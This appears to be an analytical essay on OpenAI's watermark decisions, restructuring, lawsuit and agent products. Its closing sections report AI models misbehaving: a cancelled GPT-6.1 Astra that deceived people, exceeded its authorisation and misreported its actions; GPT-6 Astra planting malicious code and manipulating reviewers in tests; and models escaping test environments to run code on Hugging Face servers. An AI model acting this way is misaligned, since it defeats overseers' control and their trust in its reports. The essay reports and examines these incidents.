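The method is a watermark. A language model writes by working out how likely each possible next word is and then choosing one. The watermark ties some of those choices to a secret key, creating a pattern that software with the key can test for. Pastor described the watermark as invisible but also wrote, confusingly, that OpenAI would give ChatGPT a "robotic style" and that experts had already noticed it. ChatGPT's favourite words are separate from the watermark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), people cannot see the watermark and it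 does not lower the quality of the text.

OpenAI gave its reasons for waiting in an update to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The watermark survived paraphrasing, but a user could remove it by translating the text or having another model reword it. The watermark might also stigmatise people who use ChatGPT because English is not their first language. False positives were rare, but there would still be many in a large volume of text. For example, a detector that wrongly flagged one human essay in a thousand would flag 10,000 in ten million. OpenAI said it had put images, audio and video first because they carried higher risks.

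Pastor reported most of these objections, along with the managers' fear that a release could damage the business. He left out the best evidence for that fear. The programmer Willison (2024) quoted the Journal's account of a survey in which nearly 30% of ChatGPT users said they would use it less if it had watermarks and a rival did not. In the same survey, 69% expected detection to lead to false accusations, which partly supports OpenAI's stated concerns. The Journal's sources said the tool had been ready for about a year and that releasing it was "just a matter of pressing a button".

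OpenAI finally introduced text watermarks in the European Union in October 2026, and explained in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (2026) that it was responding to the EU's AI Act. Southern (2026) reported in *OpenAI To Watermark ChatGPT Text In The EU, Opens API Opt-In* that OpenAI's own tests still showed that editing could weaken the mark. Information Age reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft had agreed to the same rules, so users in the EU could no longer avoid watermarks simply by switching to one of those companies.

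OpenAI's treatment of images reveals more about what it would do by choice than its compliance with the law, which was mandatory. In early 2024 it began adding metadata to images to record where they came from, even though people could remove it. It also let researchers test a detector that identified about 98% of images from OpenAI's own generator and wrongly flagged fewer than 0.5% of images not made with AI. The text detector was reportedly 99.9% effective on long enough passages.

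The risk of false accusations is a good reason not to give every teacher a text detector, but OpenAI could still have run a limited trial with researchers, which is how it is starting in the EU. The fear of losing users better explains why it withheld a finished tool for so long.

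## OpenAI's restructuring and Pastor's coverage in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI eventually changed its ownership structure because it needed money. Between December 2024 and October 2025, it replaced its 2019 capped-profit arrangement with ordinary shares. For about four months, it also planned to take control away from the nonprofit board.

### From capped profits to ordinary shares

OpenAI announced its first restructuring plan on 27 December 2024. It wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must by law weigh a stated public purpose alongside its shareholders' interests. The corporation would run the business, and the charity would receive a large block of shares and focus on health care, education and science. Directors in Toner and McCauley's position would have run a rich foundation, with no clear power to dismiss the head of OpenAI.

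OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had foreseen, and that investors would provide it only in return for conventional shares. Some had made this a condition. In March 2025 the Japanese group SoftBank agreed to invest up to $40 billion with its partners, but the amount could fall to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

In April 2025 a group of former employees and academics, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. These officials supervise charities in the states where OpenAI is headquartered and incorporated, respectively. The group mainly objected that the nonprofit's control legally protected the mission, and that no payment to the charity could make up for losing that control.

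On 5 May, OpenAI's chairman, Bret Taylor, announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all, following talks with civic leaders and the two attorneys general. OpenAI would still remove the profit cap. Altman told staff that the cap had made sense when one laboratory seemed likely to dominate AGI, but made less sense now that there were many strong competitors.

OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, once both attorneys general had agreed not to oppose it. The charity took the name OpenAI Foundation, and the ownership of the company below it was then as follows:

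- The Foundation held about 26%, worth roughly $130 billion.
- Microsoft held about 27%.
- Employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The Foundation also received a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages, so these figures are the initial stakes.

The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time, and the Foundation's own directors choose their successors. Microsoft, which owns 27% of the company, cannot elect directors to either board.

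The end of the cap is harder to judge. Under the 2023 terms, the nonprofit would have received almost nothing until OpenAI had made about $205 billion in profit, and everything after that. A 26% stake gives it a share from the first dollar. If OpenAI distributed $100 billion in total, the Foundation would now get $26 billion instead of almost nothing. If OpenAI distributed $1 trillion, the Foundation would get $260 billion plus whatever the warrant added, instead of nearly $800 billion. The two arrangements break even at about $277 billion, so the Foundation gains from the change if OpenAI becomes an ordinary success but loses if OpenAI builds the enormously valuable technology for which its founders designed the cap. This comparison is rough because investors who arrived after 2023 would have had claims of their own.

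### Whether the nonprofit's control is real

The attorneys general consented on the condition that the company's directors consider only the mission on questions of safety and security, and that a committee of the Foundation's board can halt a release. As written, these conditions are stronger than anything in the December plan.

Critics doubt that the Foundation would use these powers. When the recapitalisation closed, the Foundation's board and the company's board had almost the same members, so the directors were largely supervising themselves. Tech Brew, summarising The New Yorker's investigation of Altman, reported that his allies now filled the board and that, according to insiders, the charter no longer guided the company's behaviour. It added that the inquiry into his conduct, held after his firing, had produced no written report. OpenAI had promised the superalignment team a fifth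 of its computing power, but by the same account the team received only 1% to 2%.

The unkept promise of computing power is the most damaging of these points, because it can be checked against a number. The charge about "allies" is less precise. D'Angelo voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and was still a director at the time of the recapitalisation. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee with the final say on safety. Christiano is a former head of alignment at OpenAI who has warned of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near future. A board of loyalists would probably not have chosen him, though one member cannot stop a release alone.

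### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk tried to reverse OpenAI's commercial shift through a bid and a lawsuit. In February 2025 he led a group that offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, which the board rejected. He had also sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of abandoning the founding mission for commercial gain, particularly through the partnership with Microsoft. He sought $150 billion in the suit.

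OpenAI answered that it needed its capped-profit structure because a traditional nonprofit could not have raised enough money, and that Musk had supported commercial structures and large-scale funding while he was involved. By the time of the trial, OpenAI had abandoned the cap it was defending. The cap could have been the right compromise in 2019 and an obstacle later, but a company that raises its estimate of the money it needs every few years can justify almost any structure this way.

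The trial took place in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026 and brought out much of the evidence about Altman's firing. *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) reports that the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours in May and found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case.

Because the jury found that the claim came too late, it did not have to decide whether Altman and his colleagues had broken a promise to run OpenAI for the public good, or whether the Microsoft deal had compromised the charity. OpenAI won, but the verdict does not prove that it kept to its mission. It is still mostly up to the attorneys general, who can hold the company to the 2025 conditions, and the Foundation's directors to judge that.

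### Pastor on slow companies and tireless agents

Two of Pastor's articles from the late summer of 2026 deal with OpenAI's need, whatever its legal form, to earn what its investors expect. Both are about what OpenAI sells and to whom, so they do not show what he thinks of the recapitalisation or the verdict. They are also a tiny part of his output, as Xataka credited him with 10,265 articles by the end of September, 66 more than in late August.

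On 24 August, Pastor (2026) reported in *Me equivoqué en muchas cosas, pero sobre todo en una* on a conversation between Altman and the podcast host David Senra. Altman had expected that after GPT-4 much of the software businesses use would change and new companies would offer alternatives. He admitted that he had misjudged how quickly this would happen, because the economy has too much inertia. The headline, which translates as "I was wrong about many things, but above all about one", is more dramatic than the quotation in the text, where Altman said he was wrong about "a few things", of which speed was one.

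Altman made the admission, but Pastor gives most of the explanation himself. He argues that the problem is not technical. A person can open ChatGPT in seconds, while a company has to connect it to existing systems, check security, move data, train staff and persuade customers, which may take years. However fast the models improve, companies "keep moving at human speed". He contrasts this with the public's enthusiasm, recalling that ChatGPT reached 100 million users faster than any product before it.

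Most of this is convincing, and it explains why the same technology spread so quickly among consumers, which Altman's remark doesn't make clear. But Altman had an interest in blaming the economy instead of his product, and Pastor's explanation suits him. Pastor's list also undermines his claim that the problem is not technical. A company that checks security before letting an AI system into its files is partly checking whether the system will do only what it is told, and in 2026 OpenAI's engineers could not promise that.

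Five weeks later, Pastor wrote about Dots, the OpenAI service whose agents keep working between conversations, each with its own computer and browser in the cloud. In OpenAI's demonstration, an agent saw from a user's calendar that he would be working through dinner and, without being asked, offered him takeaway meals with prices. Pastor relays the company's account and the enthusiasm of Derrick Choi, an OpenAI employee, but warns readers that Choi's job naturally biases his opinion.

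Pastor compares Dots to a more professional version of OpenClaw, a rival agent, aimed at a wider public but above all at businesses. He writes that the user hands over not only a task but "almost a responsibility". He also points out that such agents become more useful as they learn more about their users and gain access to more of their data and services. The summary above his article calls the service very expensive.

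One can infer a connection between the two articles. A company could set an agent that can operate a computer to work on the software it already has, much as it would a new employee, which offers OpenAI a way around the inertia Altman complained of. OpenAI therefore has a commercial reason to want customers to give its agents broad access and little supervision. Whether customers should do so depends on the model that runs the agent.

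### The cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra

Dots runs on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had hesitated to release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company could not rule out that the model had "critical" hacking abilities. It expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, then released the model four weeks later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that Astra was the first of its models to reach the critical level, meaning that with the right tools and access it can find unknown security flaws and devise ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

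Other Xataka writers covered the launch. Márquez (2026) warned in the headline of *GPT-6 Astra llega como el gran salto de OpenAI* that the model would be harder to supervise. Alcolea (2026) wrote in the headline of *OpenAI acaba de lanzar su modelo de frontera* that OpenAI's chief scientist was wondering whether the industry was going too far.

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 September that OpenAI had cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. According to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026), the model was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, the ability that a service like Dots sells. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems at OpenAI, told the Journal that the model deceived people more than the previous version did and was worse at staying within what they had authorised, as EFE relayed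 in CNN Chile's *OpenAI frena el debut de su nuevo modelo de IA*. Genbeta's *OpenAI suspende el lanzamiento de un nuevo modelo de IA* (2026) adds that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission, sometimes used outside tools carelessly and did not always report truthfully what it had done. It had improved in one respect, being less lazy.

OpenAI cancelled a flagship product because of its own tests, which counts against the view that it will release anything it can sell. But the sacrifice was smaller than it looks. Businesses would be unlikely to want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so OpenAI had commercial as well as safety reasons to cancel. It also had a substitute, GPT-6.1 Sol, which it released around the time the cancellation became known. According to Genbeta, GPT-6.1 Sol has abilities comparable to GPT-6 Astra's at a lower price.

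The model that OpenAI did release, GPT-6 Astra, has related faults. Genbeta describes an experiment in which the UK's AI Security Institute switched off the model's cybersecurity filters and tested it in simulated environments. It completed an attack on the software supply chain in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. It invented false identities, used comments from fake accounts to persuade reviewers, and planted malicious code in simulated open-source projects. Nobody was harmed, and customers use the model with its filters on, but the result suggests that the cancelled version was not an isolated failure.

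Xataka also ran a story on the cancellation, but Pastor may not have written it, because Márquez, Alcolea and others cover OpenAI for the site too.

### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October, five days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, David Robinson announced in an essay for The Atlantic that he had left OpenAI. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) notes that he had spent three and a half years there and had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) describes his former job as leading transparency work on the safety team. He therefore knew well what OpenAI told the public about each model, though this doesn't mean he ran the tests himself.

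He criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which it releases a product, looks for problems and improves the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his objection that this approach "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures are growing as the systems become more capable. His main example was an incident that summer, when OpenAI's models got onto the internet through security holes during internal tests and ran code on the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to 华尔街见闻's account of the essay, OpenAI strengthened its defences afterwards and they failed again. A monitoring system raised an alarm, but nobody stopped the training run for two and a half hours.

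Robinson wanted laboratories to work more like nuclear plants, which have layers of backup so that one person's mistake does not cause a meltdown. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) centres on this comparison. Robinson wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. He also wanted researchers to find out how to make models behave safely when unobserved before anyone builds much stronger ones, and he thought the pressure to do this had to come from outside the companies. A week later, he repeated that OpenAI's "culture is broken" in an NPR interview with Simon (2026), *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

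OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. The company did add protections after the Hugging Face incident and cancel GPT-6.1 Astra. But Robinson had already granted that OpenAI improves its safeguards after failures, and OpenAI did not address his complaint that it learns by failing.

OpenAI had made a better argument when it merged safety with research and an earlier head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. Mark Chen, who leads research, told employees that safety work needed an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models and products, according to The Next Web. A safety team involved from the start can influence how a model turns out instead of only describing it in a report at the end. The risk is that safety staff then answer to the people whose launch they may need to delay.

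The cancellation does not refute Robinson. OpenAI's tests caught GPT-6.1 Astra before customers could use it, but the Hugging Face incident happened during testing, so cancelling a launch could not have prevented it. Pastor's point that agents become more useful with more access also applies inside the laboratory, because OpenAI can only find out what its models will do with tools and some freedom by giving them both.
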